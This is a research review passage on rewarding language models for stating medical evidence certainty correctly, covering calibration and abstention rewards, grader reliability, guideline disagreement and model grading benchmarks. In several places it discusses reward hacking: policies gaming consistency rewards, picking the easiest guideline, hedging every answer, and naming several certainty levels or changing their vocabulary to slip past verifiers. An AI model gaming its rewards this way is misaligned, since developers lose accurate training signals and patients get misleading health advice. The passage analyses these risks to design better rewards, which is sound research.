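They prove that this works for scoring rules with a suitable bound and point out that it fails for the logarithmic score, which is proper but unbounded. Suppose the policy's best answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the policy states that confidence. With the logarithmic score, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to write an absurd answer with 0% confidence and get 0. With the Brier score, the best answer, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.25, while the absurd one still gets 0. On questions that require combining several paragraphs,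 the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with the Brier-score reward, against 0.37 when training rewarded correctness alone. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% with the Brier-score reward and 63.0% with correctness alone.

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) rewards a model for stating confidence that matches the consistency of its answers. The model answers a question ten times, labelling each answer "sure" or "unsure", and a second model groups the answers by meaning. A "sure" answer earns the confidence reward if its group has at least five answers, and an "unsure" answer earns it if its group has fewer. An and Xu add a reward for accuracy because a model could otherwise score well by confidently repeating one wrong answer. Agreement measures the model's consistency, and all ten answers could repeat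 a popular belief about a supplement that nobody has tested properly.

The simplest of these rewards is Reinforced Hesitation, which Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, introduced. A correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$, a penalty that the developer chooses. If the policy thinks an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. That is more than 0 only if

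$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 the policy should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 10 when it is more than 90.9% sure. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice medical questions with different penalties and tested it on questions it hadn't seen:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Confidence needed | Questions answered | Correct when it answered |
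|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 99.98% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.3% | 87.0% |

With a penalty of 10, the model declined to answer 99.6% of the questions. None of the other versions had been right more than 87% of the time when they answered, so the 90.9% threshold was out of reach and declining was the sensible policy. This is another example of the constant hedge, here in a trained medical model. Milder penalties made the model somewhat selective about which questions it declined. The version trained with a penalty of 1 mostly declined 2,020 questions, and the version without a penalty got only 37.6% of those right, against 50.1% overall. Stating the penalty in the prompt did not have the same effect as training. Before any penalty training, raising the stated penalty from 1 to 5 lowered the share of declined questions from 6.6% to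 5.9%, when it should have raised it.

A patient cannot learn from any of this how good the evidence is. A model can be nearly certain that the evidence is weak, as with the probiotic for a seven-year-old, and in that case it need not decline to answer. A reward could cover both the evidence grade and the model's confidence in it if the answer being scored were the grade itself. The model would answer "low" with, say, 95% confidence, and the formula of Damani and colleagues would score that pair.

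Reinforced Hesitation needs more care when the grade is very low. The correct answer is then that the evidence is very uncertain, and it should earn +1. But a verifier that looks for expressions of doubt may classify that answer as "I don't know", which earns 0. In training, a policy that correctly reported the review's grade would then get no more reward than one that declined to answer.

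## Studies of guidelines: how dependable the grades are

The matching loss in the previous section treats the published grade as the right answer. But another team might have graded the same trials differently, and the panel might publish a new grade next year. To the extent that either happens, training teaches a policy one team's grading habits at one point in time.

### Agreement between raters

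People who follow GRADE's steps agree much more than people who rate on a general impression. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*. Ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group did two training exercises, then each rated 16 outcomes alone, first on a general impression and then with GRADE. Reliability is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the evidence rather than the rater. On general impressions, the members agreed with one another no better than the students did, with a reliability for two raters of 0.27 among members and 0.31 among students. With GRADE, it rose to 0.72 among members and 0.66 among students.

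Reliability was between 0.74 and 0.80 with three raters and between 0.79 and 0.84 with four. These figures fit the standard formula for averaging independent ratings,

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the reliability of an average over $k$ raters. Working backwards gives about 0.49 to 0.56 for one rater alone. Pairs who submitted a consensus rating did no better than pairs who worked separately, so a developer who pays for extra grading should probably average more independent ratings instead of asking raters to confer.

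Reviewers grading their own large reviews have agreed less. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, had pairs of experienced reviewers grade three reviews independently. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 in a review of bronchiolitis, a chest infection in babies, and 0.18 in one on pain after hip fracture. In a review of torn shoulder tendons, the pair agreed 58% of the time, but kappa could not be calculated because one rater gave every outcome the same grade. Imprecision caused the most trouble, partly because review teams did not normally set a clinical threshold in advance, which Core GRADE now requires. However, *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*, which summarises several such studies, lists imprecision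 among the most consistently rated problems and calls indirectness the elusive one.

Agreement between grading methods also falls as questions get harder. Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) had 13 assessors grade network meta-analyses, which compare many treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. Reliability with GRADE ranged from 0.49 to 0.70. The assessors also used a rival method, CINeMA. The two methods agreed perfectly on the simplest network, but agreement fell to 0.42 on the largest.

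This limits how well any model can match published grades. Even a policy that knew the average grade a large pool of trained raters would give would miss whenever the published grade differed from that average. Under squared loss, the part it cannot remove is about $(1-\rho)\sigma^2/9$, where $\rho$ is the reliability of the published grades and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The invented mix of claims in the previous section has a variance of 0.86. With a reliability of 0.7, the remaining loss is 0.03, compared with 0.10 for a policy that always writes "may". The best possible policy would therefore eliminate about 70% of that policy's loss, or about half if reliability were 0.5. A model that did much better on new reviews would be predicting the reviewers' quirks, or would already have had access to their ratings.

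This noise does more harm to evaluation than to training. When similar claims have received different grades, a policy trained with squared loss moves towards their average, which is probably the best available answer. It also makes sense not to penalize errors of one level, as Gumus did. Averaging doesn't help if all the raters are too strict or all are too lenient.

### What later trials did to the estimates

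*Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the grades predict how stable an estimate will be as new studies arrive. The team divided the evidence from 37 Cochrane reports into 160 documents, each containing the studies available up to some date. Pairs of researchers graded each document without the later studies, and the team then checked the estimates against those studies.

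Of the estimates graded high, 71% to 76% stayed stable, depending on the definition of stability. In an earlier survey, 208 producers and users of reviews had expected at least 86%. Of the estimates given the lowest grade, 54% stayed stable under the strictest definition, though the survey respondents had expected no more than 33%. The C index, the probability that a stable estimate had a better grade than an unstable one, was between 0.56 and 0.58, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

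The selection of reports explains some of this. All 37 had outcomes whose evidence eventually reached a high grade, so the early evidence in the sample came from questions that later trials settled. Treatments whose promising first results did not hold up, and whose evidence never became good, were unlikely to be included. That would make the low grades look stricter than they are.

Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues (2024), in *High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy*, avoided that problem by comparing original and updated versions of 150 Cochrane reviews at every grade:

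| Original certainty | Reviews | Same direction and significance after the update |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 76% |
| Low | 48 | 65% |
| Very low | 28 | 75% |

High certainty stands out, but the other levels are hard to tell apart. The sample is too small to settle whether a reward should use only two levels, high and everything else, because the 11-point gap between moderate and low could easily arise by chance or hide a real difference. The measure also makes weak evidence look more stable than it is. If a tiny trial finds a non-significant result and a second tiny trial does too, the result counts as unchanged, though nobody has learned whether the treatment works. A sensible compromise would keep the four levels but penalize confusing high with any other level more than confusing low with very low.

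Sometimes later trials overturn a practice. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, read ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40%) the practice was no better than what it had replaced, or worse, and 138 reaffirmed it. Researchers tend to test practices that they already doubt, so the 40% can't be applied to medicine as a whole. But the reversals include routine hospital practices. After a Belgian trial in 2001 reported fewer deaths, many intensive care units began holding patients' blood sugar in a tight range, and a reward written in 2008 could have favored answers that recommended this. In 2009 a trial with about 6,100 patients found that tight control raised deaths within 90 days from 24.9% to 27.5%.

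Each criterion therefore needs an expiry date as well as a publication date. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) report that guideline bodies typically take more than two years to update their advice. They tested an AI system that helps panels revise guidelines, using ten-year-old advice on choosing lenses for cataract surgery. Agreement was 13.3% with the old recommendation and 66.7% with the updated one.

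### How little evidence is of high certainty

Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022), in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective*, looked at 1,567 interventions and found that high-quality evidence did not support the effects of 94% of them. That 94% can include treatments that good trials have shown to be useless, so it is not the share of treatments with poor evidence. Among the reviews that Djulbegovic and colleagues studied, 19% had high certainty for the main outcome.

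Cardiology has more large trials than most fields, but its guidelines look similar. In *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) classified 6,329 recommendations from American and European guidelines. Level A, the top level, required several randomised trials or a single large one. It covered 8.5% of the American recommendations and 14.2% of the European ones. Even among recommendations that doctors *should* do something, the shares were only 14.2% and 21.5%. Neither body had improved on its earlier guidelines. *Rigour of Development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, which covers 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, reports that 46% of recommendations rested on expert opinion alone, again with little change over time.

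Ordinary guidelines contain so few high grades that a reward based on them would give a policy little training in saying plainly that something works. Training on a larger share of high-grade claims would help, and would also reduce the reward for hedging on every claim.

The meaning of a grade can change when its scale is revised. Jüni, Antoniou and colleagues (2025) describe the European society's new definitions in *2024 Revision of the level of evidence grading system*. Level A now usually requires at least two adequately powered trials that together give a P value below 0.005, which is much stricter than the customary 0.05. Level B has been split into B1 and B2. A recommendation that rests on one large, sound trial with a P value of 0.03 was an A by the definition that Fanaroff and colleagues used, but would normally be a B1 on the new scale. A reward that stores "level A" without the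 version of the scale will mix the old and new definitions.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE allows strong advice on low-certainty evidence only in what Guyatt calls "special circumstances", and the GRADE Working Group recognises five. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, give an example of each:

| Situation | Example | Strong recommendation |
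|---|---|---|
| The illness threatens life and treatment might help | Oseltamivir for avian influenza | For |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm well established | Azathioprine with prednisone for a scarring lung disease | Against |
| Benefits may be similar, but one option is clearly safer or cheaper | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy or stomach surgery for a lymphoma linked to *H. pylori* bacteria | For the antibiotics |
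| Benefits are similar with high certainty, but one option may be riskier | Certain newer anticoagulants in pregnancy | Against |
| The treatment might cause a catastrophe | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Against |

In practice, panels often make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence outside these five situations. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) found that 160 of the 289 strong recommendations (55%) in guidelines from 2007 to 2012 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Alexander, Brito and colleagues classified these 160 in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016). Only 25 fitted one of the five situations, and 73 should have been conditional. For another 33, the panel had graded the evidence too harshly. The remaining 29 were good practice statements,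 which give advice too obvious to test in a trial.

Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, found the same pattern in guidelines from two American sources. Of the heart associations' 232 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence, 206 met none of GRADE's exceptions, as did 82 of 122 from the society of cancer doctors. These counts probably overstate the problem, because neither source uses GRADE and some of the recommendations counted as unjustified may be statements of good practice. One example, that doctors should calculate a patient's individual risk before a heart valve procedure, is a recommendation Alexander and colleagues might have classed that way.

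The Irish guidelines that Chong and colleagues studied did better. Of their strong recommendations, 64% rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, or on no studies at all, but many of these concerned emergencies, and about seven in ten of those with some evidence fitted an exception. Chong and colleagues also say that panels might choose strong wording despite weak evidence because they face political pressure, fear that doctors will ignore conditional advice, or are sure of a benefit that they have graded as uncertain.

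It is safer for a reward to score an answer's statements about the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately. If a developer adds a rule that low certainty must go with "we suggest", the policy loses points for correctly reporting that doctors strongly recommend oseltamivir for avian influenza. If the developer copies every panel's verb, the policy learns firm wording from recommendations that should have been conditional under GRADE guidance. With separate scores, an answer could earn full marks for "doctors strongly recommend this drug, although the evidence that it saves lives is weak", which is also what a patient would want to know.

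### When guideline bodies disagree

Panels that read much the same trials gave different advice on breast screening for women in their forties. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force gave it a C, for selective use, and gave screening from 50 to 74 a B. It estimated that screening 10,000 women for ten years would prevent about 3 deaths from breast cancer if the women were in their forties and 8 if they were in their fifties. In 2018 the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care issued a conditional recommendation against screening women aged 40 to 49, based on low-certainty evidence. Women could still choose screening if they valued the possible benefit more than they minded false alarms and unnecessary treatment. In 2024 the US task force gave a B to screening every two years from 40 to 74. It relied largely on statistical models and on rising cancer rates among women in their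 forties, since no new trial had settled when to start.

Most of the disagreement is about how to weigh a small benefit against common harms, and how far to trust a model where trials are thin. A 42-year-old who asks whether to book a mammogram could get advice that is right by one of these documents and wrong by another. A reward could accept several answers by scoring the reply against each accepted guideline and keeping the highest score:

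$$R = \max_{b} \; r_b$$

where $r_b$ is the score against guideline $b$. On its own, this lets the policy follow whichever body is easiest to satisfy. The rubric should therefore require the answer to name the body it follows, use the patient's country if the question reveals it, and give credit for telling the patient that experts disagree.

American vaccine advice diverged more abruptly. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) released its own childhood schedule in response to what Fierce Healthcare's *American Academy of Pediatrics' updated immunization schedule rebukes CDC's drastic cutbacks* calls a shifting tone at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and among its advisers. On 5 January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending several vaccines for all children, including those against rotavirus, flu, meningococcal disease, and hepatitis A and B. IFLScience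 reported that these changes, together with the removal of COVID-19 in 2025, cut the CDC's list from 18 diseases to 11. According to the American Medical Association's guide for doctors, *Pediatric vaccines*, the CDC moved these vaccines to "shared clinical decision-making", which leaves the choice to parents and their doctor. The AAP's schedule of 26 January still recommended routine vaccination against 18 diseases and had barely changed since August.

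In late January, the AAP recommended routine rotavirus vaccination for healthy babies, while the CDC advised parents to discuss it with their doctor. A month earlier, the CDC had also recommended it routinely. A reward that automatically followed the latest federal schedule would have begun to penalise its previous right answer as soon as the schedule changed. A rule to follow official advice would not have settled the matter either, because at least 28 state health departments had said by 22 January that they would follow the AAP, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*. By September, several medical societies were issuing their own advice for the coming flu and COVID season.

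O'Leary (2026), writing for the AAP in *What is the difference between the AAP immunization recommendations*, says the federal decision "was not based on any new scientific evidence". If so, the strength of the recommendation changed but the certainty of the evidence did not. If a reward model stored the two separately, only the strength would be in dispute. The developer would still have to choose a source for the strength, because no formula can make that choice. The developer should disclose which source they chose and why, since the choice would affect every parent who used the model.

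### Questions and patients that guidelines miss

Many health questions have no guideline. A missing grade is different from a grade of "very low", which means that reviewers looked for evidence and found it inadequate. If a developer grades these questions "very low", the policy learns to imply that reviewers searched for evidence when nobody did. It would be more accurate to leave out the certainty criterion, or to give credit for saying that no guideline covers the question.

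Patients with several illnesses have the opposite problem, because too many guidelines apply to them. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) imagined a 79-year-old woman with diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, arthritis and chronic lung disease. A doctor who followed the guideline for each condition would have prescribed 12 drugs, some of which could interact with one another or worsen her other illnesses. They worried about schemes that pay doctors to follow guidelines. An additive rubric with one set of criteria per disease would create the same incentive for a model, because each further drug would earn points and no single guideline would penalise the total number of drugs.

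Guidelines can also mislead when doctors apply them in settings unlike those where the evidence was gathered. Maitland, Kiguli and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality after Fluid Bolus in African Children with Severe Infection*, tested rapid infusions of fluid, a standard emergency treatment in rich countries, in 3,141 children in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda. Within 48 hours, about 10.5% of the children who received the infusions had died, compared with 7.3% of those who did not. GRADE raters can lower the certainty for indirectness when the evidence comes from a different population, but the published grade applies to the population the panel had in mind. A reward that uses that grade for a question from rural Uganda omits this adjustment, so the objection Mutisya and colleagues raise about HealthBench's regional coverage also applies to guideline-anchored rewards.

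### A standard that outsiders can check

The best defence of training on grades this noisy, dated and disputed is that the bodies publish them, which allowed outsiders to discover these faults. Yao and colleagues went through the recommendations one by one and identified 288 strong ones that broke GRADE's rule. Two reviewers judged each case and mostly agreed (kappa 0.74 and 0.81). A developer could remove those recommendations from a reward.

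Preference data rarely record why an annotator chose one answer over another. An auditor can look for patterns across thousands of choices, such as a liking for long answers. But if an annotator preferred one answer about probiotics to another and gave no reason, the auditor cannot tell whether the annotator misread the evidence, knew of a newer trial or just preferred the tone. Annotators could write down their reasons and sources, but then they would be producing something close to a guideline, with fewer checks.

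The reply depends on how well panels record the reasons for their grades. None of the eight Irish guidelines named the exception that justified a strong recommendation on weak evidence, so Chong and colleagues had to work it out afterwards. Only four included a completed framework showing how the panel had moved from evidence to advice. Some publishers have begun to require more. In May 2026 the *United European Gastroenterology Journal* announced that "nominal use" of GRADE would no longer be enough for publication. Until such rules are common, a developer could limit the reward to recommendations whose panels have published their reasons, though it would then cover fewer questions.

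## Tests of grading: can language models assign an evidence grade?

After a developer chooses which published grades to trust, a verifier has to apply them. Suppose a criterion of weight $w$ rewards answers whose wording fits the certainty of the evidence. If the verifier passes an answer that fits with probability $t$ and one that doesn't fit with probability $f$, the answer that fits scores $w(t-f)$ higher on average. If the verifier cannot distinguish low certainty from high, then $t = f$, and the criterion adds noise to the reward but no training signal.

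The difficulty of the verifier's job depends on where the grade comes from. Cochrane rates the evidence on probiotics for a seven-year-old as low. A model might recall that rating from training, look it up in the review, or grade the evidence itself by reading the trials and working through the five reasons for rating down. A chatbot that cannot search relies on recall. A verifier doesn't need to grade the evidence if the criterion states the grade. The ability to grade evidence matters for the many questions that no panel has graded and for outdated reviews. Models do much better when they can look up a grade than when they have to produce one.

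### Grading a sentence on its own

The largest test, reported in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), gave models only a sentence as input. Tayebi Arasteh compiled 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and placed 20,611 of them on a four-level scale from high to very low. The 22 open-weight models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve were general models, six had extra medical training, and four were trained to reason step by step, most of them on the outputs of a stronger model.

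Each model took two tests on 3,093 graded claims. In one, it was given a claim and had to answer "high", "moderate", "low" or "very low". In the other, Tayebi Arasteh recorded the model's activations at the end of the claim. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. A linear estimator then calculated a grade from weighted sums of those numbers, using weights fitted on 14,425 other graded claims. If the estimator succeeds where the model's own answer fails, the activations contain information that is missing from the answer.

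| Median across models | Linear estimator | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact grade correct | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the assigned grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The estimators also had a median AUROC of 71.8, where guessing would give 50. AUROC here is the percentage of the time that a claim with a given grade scores higher for that grade than a claim without it, averaged over the four grades. The stated grades had almost no relation to the assigned ones. The results for the test without examples omit six models because they gave no readable grade for most claims or gave the same grade more than 80% of the time.

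Tayebi Arasteh concludes that clinical models "carry an ordered evidence-strength signal they do not express". The accuracy figures support this only weakly. A program that always answered "low", the most common grade, would have been right on 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims, or 48.5%. This is the constant hedge from the theory section, and a model that used it would have been disqualified for giving the same answer every time. Only three of the 22 estimators scored above 48.5%, and the best reached 53.7%. The AUROC and the rank correlation are better evidence, because a constant answer gets an AUROC of 50 and a rank correlation of zero. By those measures the estimators put claims in roughly the right order, though not reliably.

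### What the labels measured

The labels are a bigger problem. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database in which software extracts findings from trial reports and estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that estimate and labelled the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. GRADE raters would also consider four other reasons for rating down, would judge all the trials on an outcome together, and would not lower a trial's rating because other trials in the database were better.

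One example claim labelled "very low" is that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones. Nobody could tell from that sentence which quarter of the database its trial was in. The estimator had 14,425 examples to learn how the labels worked, while the models had at most eight. Part of the gap between 47% and 22% therefore comes from how much each could learn about the labels.

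The labels for claims from the other sources also have faults. For the US Preventive Services Task Force, Tayebi Arasteh converted grade A to high, B to moderate, C to low, and both D and I to very low. But a C or a D requires at least moderate certainty, so 26 of the 122 Task Force claims (7 with a C and 19 with a D) have a label that contradicts the Task Force's own certainty. One of them is about screening for genital herpes, which the Task Force advises against, and its label implies that this advice has very little evidence behind it. A separate US panel on community health programmes contributed 224 claims. Tayebi Arasteh labelled this panel's findings of "insufficient evidence" low, but labelled the same finding from the Task Force very low.

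These two panels supplied too few claims to change the main results much. They matter more in a test of transfer, where Tayebi Arasteh trained the estimator on two of the three grading systems and tested it on the third. The AUROC was 52.0, slightly below the 53.1 with shuffled labels. That could mean the activations contain no general measure of evidence strength, but contradictory labels would have lowered the score of even a perfect measure of certainty.

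### Grades or vocabulary?

Tayebi Arasteh's own controls suggest that the estimators detected the wording of the claims rather than medical knowledge. A classifier that only counted words and strings of letters in the claims had an AUROC of 78.9, higher than that of any of the 22 estimators. Adding the activations to these counts made the results worse for every model. After adjustment for the word-based score, the estimators' correlation with the grade was 0.11, and not statistically significant for any model. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the best estimator, which is hard to explain if the signal came from medical knowledge.

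A classifier can pick out many of the claims labeled "high" by their length and wording, without any information about the evidence. About three-quarters of these claims describe medical reversals, which are practices that a later trial overturned. They have the "high" label because the practice once seemed well supported. These entries have a median length of 130 words, compared with nine for the Task Force's claims, and one that Tayebi Arasteh prints in full contains the words "This is a reversal of".

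This also inflates the average AUROC, which counts all four grades equally even though only 77 test claims were graded high. A near-perfect score on that grade and about 60 on each of the others would average 70. When Tayebi Arasteh stayed within a single source, so that recognising the source couldn't help, the median was 59.9. Leaving whole medical topics out of the training data gave a median of 58.0. Those results ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease, and the high scores came from topics whose claims shared one source.

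Tayebi Arasteh also tried to change what models said by pushing their activations towards a higher or lower grade. In six models, this moved their stated certainty no more than a push in a random direction did. In a set of claims whose grade and truth were unrelated, the direction in the activations that predicted the grade predicted truth no better than chance, which fits the principle that certainty and truth are different. However, the high-grade and low-grade claims in that set came from different sources, so the direction may have been predicting the source rather than the grade.

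Tayebi Arasteh proposes an estimator that flags weakly supported claims (those labeled low or very low). It had a median AUROC of 69.2 and an accuracy of 70.6%. Flagging every claim would have been 72.9% accurate, because 2,255 of the test claims were weak. The estimator's ranking could still help a doctor who has time to check only some of a model's claims, because weak claims are more common near the top. But the estimator would be a poor reward, because a plain text classifier does about as well, so a policy could probably learn to avoid the flag by changing its vocabulary without changing its claim or expressing any doubt.

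The study gives a reason not to ask models like these whether an answer's certainty is right without telling them the grade. It provides little evidence about recall, because only the two panels' claims, roughly 50 of the 3,093 test claims, had a published rating to remember. It also covers no frontier model, and its largest open-weight models have only 70 billion parameters.

### Looking up the grade

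Gumus's benchmark, whose scoring rules the theory section described, tests lookup directly. In the main condition, four open-weight agents searched two databases of medical abstracts where the Cochrane review behind each question was available. They found the review in 83% to 87% of runs, depending on the agent. They gave no GRADE level, or one that was more than one level off, in 2% to 4% of runs. Always answering "moderate" would have been more than one level off on 14% of the questions.

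The agent's scores depended mostly on whether it found the review. When the agent read the review, 2.3% of its answers scored below the pass mark of 0.6, compared with 29.8% when it never retrieved it. Gumus did not assign which runs would find the review, so differences in question difficulty could explain part of the gap. But on the 42 questions where only some runs read the review, those runs still scored 0.32 higher than the others.

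The agents were much worse at using the grade in a sentence. In 92% of the runs that lost the point for wording, the agent had named an acceptable level and then described the effect in words that belong to another. The share of runs that lost this point depended on the grade:

| Certainty in the review | Runs with mismatched wording |
|---|---|
| High | 10% |
| Moderate | 29% |
| Low | 48% |
| Very low | 5% |

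The errors are most common where GRADE requires a word such as "may" or "probably". A typical mismatch was writing that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty. Gumus leaves it to doctors to decide whether such sentences should lose the point, but under the GRADE template they should, because it requires "may". Even agents that had read the review worded 18% of their answers too strongly.

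This failure is convenient for a developer who wants to reward matched wording, because the agents usually had the right grade and training would not have to teach them any medicine. About half of the runs on low-certainty questions already used suitable words, so a group of 16 answers would probably contain the mix of good and bad wording that GRPO needs.

The results are also encouraging for verifiers that read the grade from the criterion. Gumus scored the answers with a 31-billion-parameter model and again with a model from a different family. The two models agreed on 94% of the individual decisions and found mismatched wording in 26.3% and 27.7% of answers. However, doctors have not yet graded any of the answers, and both models might miss the same errors. For example, one answer called the evidence high-certainty and stated plainly that the treatment made little or no difference, while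 the Cochrane review found the effect very uncertain. The verifier accepted a later description of the certainty as low to very low, and the answer scored 0.75. A policy could learn to name several levels in one reply, so a verifier should check the main statement of the effect and mark contradictions as errors.

Recall probably raised some of the scores. Every agent scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on questions where an earlier version of the review had reached the same conclusion than on questions with no earlier version. The agents could have remembered the older review or found it during the search. Looking up a grade can also return an outdated one. In one run, an agent read a 2020 Cochrane review whose record mentioned newer reviews. It did not look for them and reported low certainty, although the current review reports high certainty that the treatment makes no difference.

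### Grading from the abstracts

Gumus reran 40 of the questions with the Cochrane library hidden and the search limited to records from before the review's search date, so the agents had to judge the evidence themselves. Their average scores on these questions fell from over 0.8 to between 0.32 and 0.57. In 43 of 160 runs the agent never answered, usually because it kept rewording its searches until it reached the limit of 40 messages. Doubling the limit on the most affected questions raised two agents' scores by about 0.29, but every agent Gumus reran still scored much lower than when it could find the review.

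Of the 117 answers that the agents submitted, 82 (70%) had wording that didn't match the review's grade, compared with 26% when the review was available. An AI model examined 17 of the failed answers and found that ten understated the certainty and two overstated it. In all ten understated answers, the agent had accurately reported what it found but did not have access to the evidence behind the higher rating. People would also have trouble grading from abstracts, which seldom describe how a trial concealed its randomisation or handled patients who dropped out. These scores are therefore a lower limit on what a model could do with the full trial reports.

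### Grading with the full evidence

Lin and colleagues used the GUIDE system, which gives models far more information, to update a guideline on cataract surgery. The system goes from a clinical question to a draft recommendation in seven steps. Agents split the question into patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes, write a plan for the review, search, screen the studies, extract the data, grade the evidence for each outcome and draft the advice. At the grading step, agents rate the evidence separately. If their ratings differ, the system sends the case to a human expert, who can also overrule any rating the agents agree on. An earlier study, *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, had five language models apply checklists of study quality and similarly left a rating undecided when the models disagreed.

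Lin and colleagues compared GUIDE's ratings with those in 12 sets of evidence from eye-care guidelines by NICE, England's guideline body. They gave each step NICE's own materials so that a poor search could not affect the grading. With one experienced specialist per set, GUIDE matched NICE's overall certainty rating 86% of the time. A single agent based on GPT-4.1 matched it 69% of the time. The single agent ran without the expert, the parallel agents or the automatic checks, so the 17-point difference can't be attributed to the expert alone.

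If a verifier used the single agent's grades and read the wording of answers perfectly, it would pass a correctly worded answer about 69% of the time and a wrongly worded one at most 31% of the time. The difference means the criterion would keep at least 38% of its intended effect on the average reward. That could be enough to train on if the errors were random, but if the grades were consistently too harsh, training would teach the policy to understate good evidence.

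Results for two other systems can be compared by GRADE domain, the term for each reason to rate evidence down. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested URSE, a rule-based program, on 115 Cochrane reviews. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a survey of such tools, reports F1 scores for EvidenceGRADEr, a text classifier. An F1 score combines the share of problems a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

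| | GUIDE with an expert, agreement | Single agent, agreement | URSE, accuracy | EvidenceGRADEr, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 83% | 70% | 73% | 0.78 |
| Inconsistency | 89% | – | 90% | 0.31 |
| Indirectness | 90% | – | – | – |
| Imprecision | 92% | – | 97% | – |
| Overall grade | 86% | 69% | 63% | 0.74 |

Risk of bias was the weakest domain for GUIDE and URSE. A program can calculate how much trials differ or how many people they enrolled, but judging bias requires interpreting what a trial report describes and noticing what it leaves out. URSE's 97% for imprecision is less impressive than it looks, because URSE rates this domain by the number of participants, whereas Core GRADE uses the confidence interval.

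Unlike kappa, these domain figures do not correct for chance agreement. If raters would agree by chance 30% of the time, 86% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.80. If most ratings fall in one category and chance agreement is 70%, the same 86% corresponds to a kappa of 0.53. URSE's overall agreement of 63% corresponds to a kappa of 0.44, the same as for the experienced human pair who graded the bronchiolitis review in the previous section. The survey also reports a kappa of 0.69 between experts and a Bayesian network, a statistical model that combines judgements using explicit probabilities.

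GUIDE's domain scores also give a real example of errors that cancel in the final grade. GUIDE matched NICE's overall grade 86% of the time, but if its mistakes in the four domains were independent, it would match NICE on all four only 61% of the time, so some of its correct grades probably rested on at least one wrong domain judgement.

An expert who reviews only the agents' disagreements can also miss errors. When GUIDE's agents extracted data, the only errors left at the end were numbers the system had omitted without an alert, because it was designed to flag mismatches. In grading, two agents built on similar models could misread a GRADE rule in the same way, and the expert would not see the error. A developer who uses GUIDE's method to write rubrics should therefore have experts check a random sample of the ratings the agents agree on.

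Memorization could also explain some of GUIDE's success, because the NICE guidelines may have been in the models' training data. Lin and colleagues tested this with six sets of evidence published after the models' training ended and reported that performance held up.

### Where risk-of-bias ratings go wrong

Many researchers have tested language models on risk of bias alone, usually with Cochrane's RoB 2 tool. Reviewers using this tool answer questions about five aspects of a trial, such as randomisation and missing data, and rate the trial as low risk, some concerns or high risk. The results of these tests vary widely with the model and the set of trials.

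*Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) reports only slight to fair agreement between Claude 2, an older model, and human reviewers on the risk of bias in 100 trials. *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers* (Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of ChatGPT customised for the task, which gave the same overall rating as the researchers 47% of the time and the same answer on 59% of all judgements. ChatGPT-4o did better in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*. Its overall agreement with reviewers was well above that of some human pairs in earlier research, but below the best pairs' roughly 80%.

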